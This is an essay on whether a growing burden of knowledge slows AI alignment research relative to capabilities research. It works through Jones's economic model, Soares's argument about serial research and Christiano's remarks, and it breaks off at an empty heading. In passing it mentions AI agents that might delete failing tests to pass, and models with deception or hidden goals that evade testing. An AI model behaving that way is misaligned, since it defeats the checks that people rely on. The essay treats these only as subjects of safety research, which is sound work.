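# Does a growing burden of knowledge slow human alignment research relative to capabilities research?

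## What the burden of knowledge is and how it could differ between two fields

The burden of knowledge is the amount a newcomer must learn before they can add to a field. The idea comes from the economics of innovation, where Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University has developed it since 2005 to explain why inventors and scientists seem to need longer training, narrower expertise and larger teams than their predecessors. Every researcher has to study to reach the knowledge frontier, the edge of what a field knows, and the distance to it can change from one generation to the next. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) credited Albert Einstein with perhaps the best statement of the problem. In 1932 Einstein thought it inevitable that an individual's work would be "confined to a smaller and smaller section" of science.

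Some AI researchers work on making AI systems more powerful, and others work on making them safe and controllable. Trouble follows if safety research falls too far behind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants developers to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). If the burden of knowledge is heavier in safety research, or grows faster there, that would be one reason for it to lag. There are few direct comparisons of the two fields, so much of the argument has to rely on indirect data and on the economics of how people decide what to learn.

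### The two fields

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Training a chatbot to say that it does not know an answer, instead of inventing one, is alignment research. So is giving an AI agent a programming task in which it could take a shortcut, such as deleting a failing test, and observing whether it does.

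Capabilities research is work on making AI systems do more, or do the same things at lower cost. Examples include finding a training method that lets a model solve harder mathematics problems and rewriting a model's software so that it answers the same questions on half as many chips.

Some work advances both alignment and capabilities. Teaching a model to follow instructions brings it closer to what its users intend and also makes it a better product. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts the ability to look inside a model among the things that decide whether people lose control of it, but an engineer can use the same tools to find out why the model is bad at arithmetic. Safety researchers also rely on capabilities work. *The Checklist*, an essay on safety work inside an AI company, describes staying close to the frontier of the technology as perhaps the top priority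 in the early phase of that work, because the company's safety research depends on access to frontier technology.

Researchers can still roughly separate the two fields by purpose, as Anthropic does in one of its rules. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes the rule, under which the company will wait 14 days before it applies a new frontier model to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Sorting by purpose works for most projects but poorly for those that belong to both fields, so any count of people or papers in each field is imprecise.

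### Jones's model

The fullest account of the mechanism is in Jones (2005), *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*. It pictures knowledge as a circle with a circumference of 1. A future innovator picks a spot on the circle and a breadth b, the share of the circle to master. Knowledge also has a depth D, which is how much there is to learn at each point before reaching the frontier. The amount a person learns is b times D, and the cost of learning it is

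E = (bD)^ε

where the exponent ε sets how steeply the cost climbs. If ε is 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much. In the basic model the cost is money or effort. In an extended version it also includes years without income.

Depth changes as technology advances:

D = X^δ

Here X is the productivity of the economy, which stands in for the state of technology. A positive δ means that progress pushes the frontier further away from newcomers. Jones leaves the sign of δ open, and a negative δ means that progress brings the frontier closer. That can happen when a new idea replaces old ones instead of adding to them. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives astronomy as the example. By the fifteenth century, an astronomer could spend a lifetime mastering the loops within loops that Ptolemy's system needed to keep the Earth at the centre. After Copernicus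 put the Sun there, nobody had to learn the loops to improve the theory. A commenter on the post doubted that such clean replacements are common. Physics students still begin with Newton, a century after Einstein. Whoever builds the new theory also has to master the old one well enough to show why the new one is better, so it is the next generation that has less to learn.

Breadth is worth paying for because people with more facts and methods at hand have more to combine. In the model an innovator's productivity is proportional to b^β, so β measures how much breadth matters. Each person picks the b that leaves the most lifetime income after the cost of training. The solution is simple: spend the fraction β/ε of lifetime income on training, however deep the field is. (This needs ε to be larger than β. Otherwise the best choice is to learn everything.)

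People whose knowledge is too narrow to carry out an idea alone can do it in a team. Each idea requires some breadth of knowledge k, and each person has breadth b. One person can carry out the idea alone if b is at least k. Otherwise it takes k/b people, rounded up.

Suppose, for example, that the breadth ideas need is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that innovators start with b = 0.5. They can carry out alone the half of their ideas that need a breadth of 0.5 or less. The other half need two people, so the average team has 1.5 members. If D doubles while training stays fixed, the product bD cannot change, so b falls to 0.25, whatever the value of ε. Innovators can now carry out only 25% of their ideas alone. Another 25% need two people, 25% need three and 25% need four, so the average team has 2.5 members. If D doubles again, the solo share drops to 12.5% and the average team grows to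 4.5. An innovator who kept b = 0.5 through the first doubling would need 2^ε times as much training, or four times as much if ε is 2.

Jones notes that specialists may have narrower ideas as well as narrower knowledge. In that case, teams grow only if people's "reach", the average breadth of their ideas, shrinks more slowly than their "grasp", the breadth of what they know. A field could therefore have a heavy burden of knowledge and still publish papers with few authors, if its members limit their problems to what one person can handle.

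### Six predictions, one of them surprising

In a growing economy training does not stay fixed. Incomes rise, people go on spending the same fraction of them on training, and so training grows too. Whether expertise narrows depends on which grows faster, the learning people can afford or the depth of what there is to learn. Take ε = 2 again. When productivity and incomes rise by 10%, people spend 10% more on training, which buys them about 5% more knowledge. If depth has grown by more than 5% in the meantime, they cover a smaller share of the circle than their predecessors did. The general condition is δ > 1/ε. From this Jones derives three predictions about change over time and three about differences between fields:

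| | Over time | Between fields at one moment |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rises as incomes rise | The same in every field |
| Specialisation | Rises if δ > 1/ε | Greater where knowledge is deeper |
| Team size | Rises if δ > 1/ε | Larger where knowledge is deeper |

As people get richer, they buy more education, so training gets longer over time even if the frontier of knowledge stands still. Longer doctorates alone therefore don't prove that the burden of knowledge is rising. Longer training together with narrower expertise is hard to explain without a rising burden, because if the frontier were no further away, people who chose to cover less ground should have needed less schooling.

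In the model, people in deep fields train no longer than people in shallow ones. People choose a career once, at birth, and enter the field with the highest lifetime income. Suppose one field is twice as deep as another and otherwise identical. At first it pays less, because the same training covers half the breadth. Fewer people enter, and those who do duplicate each other's work less, so each has more new ideas to sell. This continues until the deep field pays as well as the shallow one. The number of people in the deeper field depends on how much crowding reduces income. If crowding and breadth both have an exponent of 0.5, the deeper field ends up with half as many people. Once incomes are equal, training is equal too, because it is a fixed fraction of income. People handle all of the extra depth by specializing more narrowly and working in bigger teams.

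Patent records fit this, at least for inventors. Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, found little variation across fields in the age at first invention. If the same holds for AI, any difference between alignment and capabilities research should appear in specialisation, team size and perhaps headcount, rather than in entry time (the time from starting to train for a field to a first independent contribution).

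### Does the evening-out hold for alignment?

The result depends on assumptions that fit some parts of alignment research better than others. It assumes that higher pay draws more people into a field and that pay depends on what a person can do. Philanthropic foundations fund part of alignment research, and a foundation that funds a fixed number of posts limits the entry that would otherwise equalize incomes. If it also pays everyone the same stipend, researchers earn nothing extra for broader knowledge, and one who cared only about money would train just enough to win the grant.

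Many entrants care about more than money, and the effect on their training depends on what else they care about. If being part of the effort is worth a fixed sum to each of them, regardless of what they achieve, they will accept lower pay. Since the model ties training to pay, they will also train less than people in an equally deep field without a mission. If they instead care about results, so that every discovery is worth something to them on top of their salary, the mission affects training the same way pay does. Broader training is then worthwhile again, and training evens out between the fields as before. Both motives surely exist, and nobody has measured the mix.

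Short time horizons favor shorter training. In the extended model, where learning takes years, people put a smaller share of income into training the higher their risk of dying early. A researcher who expects powerful AI to settle matters within a few years has a similar reason to train for less time. This would create a difference between the fields only if alignment researchers held that belief more firmly than capabilities researchers, which is far from obvious. The model's one-time choice at birth also fits alignment badly, because people come to the field from physics, philosophy or software engineering with much of their training already done. How long their entry took therefore depends on whether that earlier training counts. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* estimates that getting near the frontier takes about six months to a year, but the figure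 would be much higher if it included a mathematics degree.

Jones also assumes that each field has its own closed circle of knowledge, which contains everything people need to carry out the field's ideas. Alignment research does not fit this assumption, because studying how an AI model behaves requires knowing a good deal about how people build such models.

However, AI companies employ both alignment and capabilities researchers, and a machine-learning engineer can move between the two kinds of work without going back to university. Where that is so, pay and training should even out between the fields faster than the model requires. It is therefore reasonable to assume, as a first guess, that they even out at the large companies, but this is doubtful for the part of the field that depends on grants. In both settings, a short entry time is not good evidence of a light burden of knowledge,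 because low pay, flat stipends and hurry would also shorten it.

### A different idea: the easy discoveries are gone

Research can also get harder because people have already made the easy discoveries, which economists call "fishing out". It is easy to confuse with the burden of knowledge, since both reduce how much each researcher achieves in a year. If researchers could take a pill that taught them everything their field knows, the burden of knowledge would disappear, but the remaining problems would be just as hard.

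In Jones's model the two have separate terms. Along a steady path, productivity grows at the rate

g = (1 − σ) · g_L / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

where g_L is population growth and σ is the harm done by crowding. The parameter χ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is negative if earlier discoveries have used up the good ideas, and positive if they open the way to new ones. The burden of knowledge is the term β(δ − 1/ε). Suppose that population grows by 1% a year, σ and χ are both 0.5, and the burden term is zero. Productivity then grows by 1% a year. Raising the burden term to 0.5 halves that, and so does leaving it at zero and lowering χ to 0. Anyone who saw only the growth rate could not tell which had happened, and Jones concedes that productivity data alone cannot easily separate the two. His way out is to look at individuals, because used-up ideas give no particular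 reason for people to specialise or to form larger teams.

The best-known evidence that research is getting harder doesn't show why. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists compared research effort with results in several industries. Doubling computer-chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Some readers conclude that "ideas naturally get harder to find, because that's just how it is", as *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* puts it. Others doubt that ideas have become harder to find. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents per dollar of research spending instead of inferring ideas from growth. They found that the average firm's ratio had risen by 50% since 1977. The data are too noisy to establish a real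 increase, but they don't show the fall we would expect from Bloom's account. On this view, companies invent as well as ever, but markets have become worse at spreading their inventions.

Institutions could also be the cause. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* attributes the ageing authors and growing teams of academic science to grant reviewers who favour established people and safe, labour-intensive projects. This explanation is harder to rule out, because it would produce the same signs that Jones uses to distinguish a burden of knowledge from fished-out ideas. It explains patents less well, because no grant committee decides which inventors work together.

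Distinguishing a burden of knowledge from a shortage of easy problems matters because the remedies differ. Better textbooks and courses, or an AI system that has read the whole literature, reduce the burden of knowledge but don't help a field that has run out of easy problems. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that AI's ability to combine wide-ranging knowledge could overcome the narrowness of human experts, and he uses a separate parameter for whether research gets easier or harder as it goes on. A young field like alignment might have plenty of easy discoveries left and still require researchers to learn a lot before they can make them.

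### Four questions in one

Whether a growing burden of knowledge slows alignment research relative to capabilities research is really four questions:

- **Level:** how much must a newcomer to each field learn today?
- **Growth:** how fast is that amount rising?
- **Effect on output:** how much less does each researcher produce when it rises?
- **Difference:** is the loss larger in alignment than in capabilities?

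The field with the smaller burden of knowledge can still be slowed more, because the slowdown depends on the burden's proportional growth. As an invented example, suppose the depth of capabilities research rises from 8 to 12 and that of alignment research from 2 to 4, with training fixed in both. Alignment remains the easier field to enter, but its burden doubles while that of capabilities grows by half. Breadth therefore falls by a half in alignment and by a third in capabilities. If β, the exponent on breadth, is 0.5, output per researcher drops by 29% in alignment and 18% in capabilities, which leaves alignment about 13% worse off relative to capabilities. If β is 0.1, the drops are 7% and 4%, and the relative loss is about 3%, which a modest change in funding could hide.

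Both fields need some of the same knowledge, which further complicates the comparison. When a new way of building models appears, researchers in both fields have to learn it. If the burden rises equally for everyone, it slows both fields without slowing one relative to the other. Most of the available measurements cannot separate this shared burden from the burden specific to each field. For example, Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, found that teams and reference lists in AI papers were growing and took this as a sign of a rising burden. A commenter replied that changing habits of collaboration and citation could explain much of the growth. Even if Harrison is right, the figures describe AI research as a whole, so we can't tell from them which of the two fields has the heavier burden.

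## The case that alignment research carries the heavier burden

People who think alignment research is at a disadvantage usually argue that the work has to be done step by step, so extra researchers cannot make up for lost years. They seldom cite team sizes, reference lists or even training time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, gave a numerical version of the argument in 2022. He was answering researchers who defend projects that advance both alignment and capabilities by arguing that the projects help alignment more.

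### A toy model with a deadline

Suppose that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are parallel work, in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. A perfectly organised field of 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people over ten years, with one in ten doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years are serial work, made up of four 25-year chains of steps that must be done in order. The chains can run at the same time, but adding people would not shorten any of them.

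If AGI is 26 years away, four people who start today will finish their chains with a year to spare. If somebody speeds up AI so that AGI arrives after 24 years, every chain stops a year short. The field could by then have done 996 of its 1,000 person-years of work and still have none of the four results. That would not change if the project that brought the date forward also completed all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares calls this trade "a death sentence", even though the project would complete far more work than the four person-years it leaves undone.

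The outcome is this stark only because AGI arrives so close to the end of the chains. Losing two years would do no harm if AGI were 40 years away, and the chains would not have finished anyway if it were 20 years away. One commenter asked Soares for numbers, since almost everything people do has some effect on when AGI arrives and other effects may matter more. Soares's model gives a rough answer if we assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The chains then have a 62.5% chance of finishing in time, and a project that brings AGI forward by two years lowers it to 57.5%. If the project also raised the chance of finishing the parallel work from 80% to 100%, and the two chances are independent, the overall chance of success would rise from 50% to 57.5%, so the trade would be worth making.

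The parallel work could also be the slower part. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, guessed that the world had about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 capabilities researchers. At Soares's assumed success rate, 300 people do 15 useful person-years of work a year, so the 900 useful person-years of parallel work would take them 60 years. The field would need 720 people to finish the parallel work as fast as the serial chains. On these illustrative figures, serial labour would have been the bottleneck, as Soares says it is, only if the field had been more than twice as large.

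### Why the steps might have to follow one another

Soares expects long chains because of the history of mathematics and physics. As he reads it, a field often grows up around slightly wrong concepts, and its founders are too used to them to see past them. The next generation learns the half-built theory as students, which gives them enough technical skill to see what is still confused while they are young enough to look for a different approach. He sees this pattern in analysis, meta-mathematics and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, even 25 years seems fast to him, so a rush of talent and money in the last five years before AGI will come too late.

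Not all alignment research would be like this. Soares's rule of thumb is that work close to observing how present systems behave is more parallel, because many people can observe at once, while work that needs a good theory of minds or optimisation is more serial. His clearest example of parallel work is a hypothetical one in which many researchers study the thoughts of a single artificial mind, using tools that make it readable. He places much current research in between. Even observation sometimes has to wait for a serial step. In one commenter's example, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) needs somebody to find a good way to interpret transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, before many people can share the work.

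Long chains put alignment behind only if capabilities research has shorter ones, and Soares's toy model doesn't include capabilities research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had compared the two nine years earlier in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). He wrote that research on Friendly AI, his term for AI that is safe by design, seemed "mathier and more insight-based", while people building unsafe AI could more easily cobble together lots of pieces and would gain more from raw computing power. In a later discussion he gave odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that safety has such insight-heavy problems and parallelises worse because of them. He called this the main weak point of his argument.

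Work on language models fits his picture of capabilities research fairly well. One team can change the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another, while another improves the optimiser, which adjusts the model during training. Others write faster code for the chips or design better chips. Most of these gains can go into the same model.

His picture of alignment is harder to confirm. One commenter objected that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are about the most serial things people do, and that engineering is much more parallel, as the pace of wartime technical progress suggests. Another agreed that engineers can divide up the work once somebody has supplied a framework, but said Soares chose theoretical examples because nobody yet knew how to align a powerful AI even in principle. Their disagreement is about whether alignment has reached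 the engineering stage.

Some researchers think that little of the work is serial. A reply to the 2020 forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* cited an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject Yudkowsky's claim. Others doubt that much serial progress is possible in advance, since people cannot align a system before they know how it learns. One compared alignment to nuclear fusion safety, which nobody can study apart from fusion itself. If that is right, the early years of a 25-year chain of research are largely wasted.

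In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez urged more alignment researchers to work on delaying AGI. They valued an extra year just before AGI more than an extra year now, because by then the field would have more people and would know what kind of system it was dealing with. They also listed serial research time among the benefits of delay, but described it only as something "which some believe to be the bottleneck".

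Some people find the serial view plausible but work as if it were false. One commenter allowed that safety may need more conceptual depth than capabilities, but thought that the effort is probably doomed if it does, so it is better to bet on experiments being enough. That is a reasonable way to choose a project, but it means that the popularity of experimental work is weak evidence that experiments are enough.

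### Researchers who do not "stack"

Soares also argues from experience that skilled alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. He says that anyone with the drive to lead research sets off in a new direction. By his account, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes don't help each other, John Wentworth speeds up neither, Adam Shimi helps none of those three, and Vanessa Kosoy's work doesn't overlap with that of the other four. He allows that a researcher known as Diffractor seems to have sped up Kosoy, and that good support might double a leader's pace. But he had tried several ways to get leaders to work in the same direction, and they all failed. He thinks the range of possible approaches is so wide, and research intuitions so varied, that two people who can lead rarely want to pursue the same approach.

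In the simplest version of this, every path takes 30 years, so the solution comes 30 years after the first person starts, however many others join. A commenter instead assumed that the time each path takes is random, with an average of 30 years and the same chance of a breakthrough in any year. With n people on n separate paths, the first breakthrough then comes after 30/n years on average. Ten people would need three years, the same as if their work had added up perfectly.

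That is too optimistic if every path needs some minimum time, as another commenter suggested. If the minimum is 15 years and a random wait adds another 15 on average, one person needs 30 years on average, five people need 18, and fifteen need 16. Most of the time saved comes from the first few people added.

Another reason to try many paths is that some never work. If each has a one-in-ten chance of ever working, five independent paths give a 41% chance that at least one does, and twenty give 88%. Soares calls this spreading out healthy and thinks many fields began this way, but he worries about how little time it saves.

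None of this is clearly specific to alignment. One commenter noted that no complex project, including building AI, finishes in a quarter of the time with four times the staff. Another put part of the blame on habits, since academic journals force researchers to build on earlier work, whereas the forums where much alignment research appears reward them for inventing their own version. If so, better editors could fix some of the problem.

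Failure to stack is also odd evidence for a burden of knowledge, because in Jones's model a heavy burden pushes specialists into teams, whereas Soares describes leaders who each pursue their own idea. One commenter wondered what an elementary textbook would look like if all the major alignment researchers wrote it together. If they agreed on very little, the book would be thin, and a newcomer could read it quickly and start on yet another idea. Joining an existing programme could still take a lot of study. Kosoy's, for instance, has its own mathematics, which may be one reason few people join it. But failed attempts can save newcomers time, since reading why an approach failed is quicker than trying it.

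### Long chains and long training

Serial work and the burden of knowledge can occur separately, though they are easy to confuse because both delay results and hiring more people fixes neither quickly. A medical trial that follows patients for ten years is a long serial chain, even if new staff can learn the procedure in a month. Designing a bridge takes years of training, but a country with a thousand trained engineers can design many bridges at once. Soares's four chains include no training time.

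Training starts to matter when a chain of work takes longer than the careers of the people doing it. Katja Grace (2013), in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, made a related point in reply to Yudkowsky's argument that faster economic growth is bad for safety. She wrote that growth lets each researcher get more done in a career before somebody else takes over "starting off again ignorant". She concluded that growth should help work that is hard to split among researchers.

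A burden of knowledge would lengthen a chain of work at the handovers. Suppose a chain needs 25 years of work, and each person works for ten years and then leaves. If a successor needs three years to catch up and starts only after the predecessor has gone, the chain takes 31 years: ten of work, three of study, ten of work, three of study and five of work. If the burden grows, so that the second successor needs six years, the total is 34. A perfect textbook that removed the need to catch up would bring the total back to 25 years, but no lower. Hiring each successor early enough to study while the predecessor is still working would do the same. This requires extra salaries but adds no time, so the burden does the most harm where people leave without warning or nobody pays for apprentices.

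A growing burden of knowledge could do more damage to the generational renewal that Soares describes. He wants people who have mastered the existing theory and are still young enough to replace it. If they started training at 22 and lost their fresh perspective at 40, lengthening their training from six years to 12 would cut the time they had to overturn the theory from 12 years to six. Soares does not make this argument himself, and there are no data on whether alignment researchers lose their fresh perspective at a particular age.

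A more pessimistic view is that today's researchers are not clever enough. According to a commenter on *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, MIRI's slim hope now rests mostly on nobody building superhuman AI until much smarter researchers exist. The commenter thought producing such researchers would probably take centuries unless technology for improving human thinking proves easier than most people expect. Smarter researchers would learn faster and take each step faster, so this view could be right whether the problem is a long chain of steps or the amount there is to learn.

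### More to know than a capabilities researcher

A more direct argument for a heavier burden is that alignment researchers have more to learn. On top of machine learning, they need to know how training can give a model a goal its developers did not intend, how people can supervise work they cannot check themselves, and what counts as evidence of safety when a model may behave differently during testing. Capabilities researchers also need to know machine learning, but they can skip most of these other topics.

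This is an inference, since neither Soares nor Yudkowsky makes the case this way. Larsen and colleagues give it some support in a list of useful skills. They rate a strong understanding of safety material and knowledge of machine learning as about equally useful for technical safety research and for efforts to delay AGI, but they do not compare alignment researchers with capabilities researchers.

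Some of the extra material that alignment researchers must learn is not in any textbook. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, wrote in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) that mentors have a lot of knowledge that newcomers can hardly get elsewhere. He distinguished research leads, who need their own view of what could go wrong with AI and how their work would help, from contributors and engineers. Contributors are relatively easy to train because their courses depend on machine-learning tutors, who are plentiful, but leads are scarce. Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, shrank partly because it could not train or hire enough research managers. After a long hiring freeze, MIRI took on five people as soon as one new researcher joined.

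If Kidd is right, the machine learning that both fields share is the easier part of an alignment education, and the heavy burden falls on the few people who will lead. Capabilities research surely has unwritten knowledge too, such as how to keep a large training run from failing, and Kidd does not say in his memo which field has more. He also differs from Soares in concluding that more research should happen in parallel, partly because time is short and partly so that the field's plans do not all fail for the same reason.

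Suppose that machine learning amounts to four units of knowledge and the safety material adds one, so that an alignment researcher has 25% more to learn than a capabilities researcher. In Jones's model, with equal training, the alignment researcher's breadth is a fifth lower. If β, the exponent on breadth, is 0.5, output per person is about 11% lower, and if β is 0.1, it is about 2% lower. But an alignment researcher may not need all four units of machine learning. Someone can test chatbots for deception without knowing how to spread a training run over thousands of chips. If alignment researchers can skip one unit, the two burdens are equal, and if they can skip more, theirs is lighter.

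A heavier burden can also grow more slowly. If machine learning doubles from four units to eight while the safety material stays at one, the burden on capabilities researchers rises by 100%, while the burden on alignment researchers rises from five to nine, or 80%. Alignment's burden grows faster only if the safety material grows by a larger percentage than machine learning does. If the safety material tripled while machine learning doubled, alignment's burden would rise from five to eleven, or 120%. A young field that starts from little could easily grow at that rate. Some of its knowledge may also go out of date because, as Kidd notes, new kinds of AI considerably change researchers' views of the dangers and the direction of their research.

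## The case that alignment research is easier to enter than capabilities research

A newcomer to a young field has little to read before reaching an open question. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then on OpenAI's safety team, told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that each machine-learning conference now had a few papers aimed explicitly at getting AI to do what people want, up from none or one. A diligent student could probably have read a year's worth of those papers in a week or two.

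People who knew little about AI could work on some of the questions. Christiano was working on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue and a human judge decides which was more honest and helpful. The method is useful only if telling the truth is the best way to win. He thought philosophers could study when debates lead to the truth, which he said "is not really a question about computers in any sense". He also wanted to hire software engineers with no research background who were willing to spend some months learning machine learning.

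Christiano did not say that capabilities researchers have more to learn, so the comparison between the fields is an inference from remarks like these.

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that they have not yet agreed on what they are studying or how to study it. Newcomers can skip ideas that have fallen out of use. Suppose researchers in a field add one unit of knowledge a year, and each unit takes three months to learn. If every unit stays useful, somebody who joins after 20 years needs five years to catch up. If each unit is out of date after four years, a newcomer never has more than four to learn and can catch up in about a year. But then the field also has only four units of useful knowledge after 20 years of work.

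Some knowledge about alignment does go out of date like this, because new kinds of AI change researchers' views of the dangers, as Kidd noted. But some of it lasts longer. In the 2018 interview, Christiano gave the example of someone working in the 1960s on aligning expert systems, programs that reason from a large store of rules and facts. He thought many of the philosophical difficulties would have been basically the same as with today's systems.

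Youth is also a temporary advantage, since a literature that starts from a handful of papers can double many times in a decade.

### Leaving out the inner workings

Christiano described how an alignment researcher could skip much of machine learning by treating the AI as a black box that takes inputs, produces outputs and adjusts itself to score better on whatever objective people give it. As long as capabilities researchers keep building systems of that kind, the alignment researcher need not care much about what is inside, and a design that looks very different to the people who build models could change nothing that matters for alignment. This challenges an assumption made by those who think alignment has the heavier burden, which is that its researchers must learn machine learning and then the safety material on top.

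In the earlier example, machine learning was four units of knowledge and the safety material was one. If an alignment researcher needs only one of the four machine learning units, they have two units to learn in total, half as many as a capabilities researcher. With equal training, the alignment researcher then has twice the breadth, which in Jones's model raises output per person by 41% if β is 0.5 and by 7% if β is 0.1.

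Some of the safety material may also be familiar to newcomers under other names. One commenter on Soares's argument said that anyone who has set a reward by hand in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, already half knows two of the field's central ideas: sometimes the reward is wrong, and sometimes the system does not properly pursue it.

How much a researcher needs to know about how models work depends on the project. A philosopher studying debate can ignore nearly all of it, while an interpretability researcher has to study a model's internals. Treating models as black boxes would also fail if, as MIRI's researchers suspected, nobody can make a system safe by choosing its objective and training it harder. In their view, researchers have to understand how the system works internally, which requires learning much more.

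### What Christiano said about working in parallel

The 2020 discussion *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* cites Christiano against Yudkowsky, but the passage it quotes is about the overall speed of AI progress, not about dividing up work. Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people should be happy if all AI progress, in both safety and capabilities, went 20% faster. Christiano answered that it would not matter much for alignment, since it would mostly make everything happen sooner.

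Wiblin's question assumes that both fields speed up equally. Yudkowsky disputes this. He worried that economic growth would speed up capabilities more than safety. Suppose alignment needs 30 years and AGI is 26 years away. If both go 20% faster, alignment takes 25 years and AGI arrives after about 21.7, so alignment is still late. If alignment needs 24 years, it comes first with or without the speed-up. An equal speed-up can never change which comes first, and Yudkowsky could agree with this.

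Christiano guessed in 2018 that a researcher who got a year ahead would be about 11 months ahead after five years and eight months ahead after ten, because other people would rediscover the same things. In Soares's 25-year chains, by contrast, a year gained at the start is still a full year at the end. If latecomers can make up a third of the lead in a decade, either the chains are not so strict or later researchers get through the steps faster.

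He also expected individual newcomers to make a difference. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he supposed that solving alignment might cut a 10% risk of disaster to 5%. He said so few people worked on it that one more could easily achieve a thousandth of that cut, or a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the disaster. If all the work had to be done in sequence, a newcomer would add almost nothing. But Christiano based his estimate on the field being small, so the thousandth person could still contribute very little even if the next one contributes a lot.

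More people speed up research only if they can divide it into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two teams who write the same paper have achieved no more than one team would have.

Christiano's own programme met the first two conditions. His team wanted to build and test systems for debate while others were still working out whether debate was a good idea in principle. Suppose each job takes two years and there is an even chance that the idea is bad. Doing the jobs at the same time saves two years, but there is an even chance that the engineers will have built something nobody should use. That risk may well be worth taking when time is short. Working in parallel also means that a count of busy researchers overstates how much of their work will eventually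 fit together.

This makes Soares's picture of a few chains of research that can't be shortened less likely to be complete, but it doesn't show that alignment is easier to divide up than capabilities research.

### What it takes to train a frontier model

The other half of the case is that capabilities research has become hard to enter. To train a leading language model, a company has to gather and filter an enormous amount of text and split the model across thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results without long delays. It also has to decide which improvements to include. A full-sized run is too expensive to repeat, so researchers usually test improvements on small models first, and they need to know which gains will hold at a larger scale.

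Hardware and software also fail during large training runs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on more than 16,000 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The people running it had to work out whether a problem came from a broken chip, a software fault or a flaw in the training method. Few students can practise this, because university courses don't have that many chips.

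Companies handle this much knowledge by dividing it. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 (2023) list separate leads for supercomputing, hardware correctness, throughput, uptime and data, among others. This fits Jones's model, which predicts large teams of narrow specialists in a deep field. OpenAI did not publish how large GPT-4 was, how it was trained or how its data was put together, so an outsider would have had to rediscover much of what these specialists knew.

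Christiano expected as much in 2018, when he said that building powerful AI would probably take very large coalitions with a lot of hardware and many researchers. In the comments on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI...*, a reader said that individual tasks take longer in capabilities research than in safety research. The author was happy to defer to the reader and asked whether the reason was large evaluations or pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model. If so, much of the extra time is spent waiting for machines and doesn't come from a burden of knowledge.

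Large teams are ambiguous evidence too. A company may need many people because there is a lot of work to do, even if each of them could learn the job quickly. The GPT-4 credits also cover alignment staff, so they don't separate the two fields. And a field's depth need not slow any one person's entry, because someone who keeps the chips running can know almost nothing about filtering text. When Christiano said that engineers could join his team after some months of study, he was describing a job at OpenAI, a leading AI company. OpenAI had only about 60 full-time staff then, and training runs have grown a great deal since, but the example shows that a company can take in newcomers quickly if it gives them a small enough part of the work.

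Unpublished know-how makes capabilities research hard to do from outside a company, but it is weaker evidence that the work takes long to learn once a company has hired you. It may take someone outside a year to rediscover a trick that a colleague could explain to a new employee in an afternoon, and such a trick adds almost nothing to the new employee's burden of knowledge.

### Does the know-how burden alignment researchers too?

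Christiano thought that safety researchers who want to understand how to build aligned AI need to be somewhere with reasonably good machine learning, but not at the cutting edge. But he thought those who want to change how a company builds its most powerful system have to be involved in building it. They need the company's private knowledge, or at least enough of it to tell whether a safety method will work there.

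Christiano's own career fits this division. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, he said that he left OpenAI largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical alignment work and thought the company was not the best place for it. *The Checklist* gives the opposite advice, to stay close to the frontier, but it is about safety work inside an AI company.

Alignment researchers at a company may have the most to learn of anyone, because they need the safety material in addition to machine learning. Christiano said that running debate at scale was hard for the same reasons that AI is hard, and also because of the human judges. A judge's time is so expensive that the team would have to train models to imitate the judge. Even the safety researchers whose roles were nominally furthest from engineering spent much of their time getting experiments to run.

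Researchers outside the companies can't learn the private know-how, so they have less to study, but their results may not apply to the companies' models. For example, an outsider might quickly reach the frontier of public knowledge and develop a test for hidden goals on a small public model, but never find out that a company's unpublished training method makes the test useless. Differences in equipment widen the gap between insiders and outsiders. One commenter thought that an hour's work by a strong researcher at a well-funded laboratory was worth vastly more than an hour's work by a student with few chips and no polished code for running experiments.

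The claim that alignment is easier to enter is most convincing for theory and for experiments on small or public models, but it is weak for work on systems companies are about to release.

### Quick to enter, slow to advance

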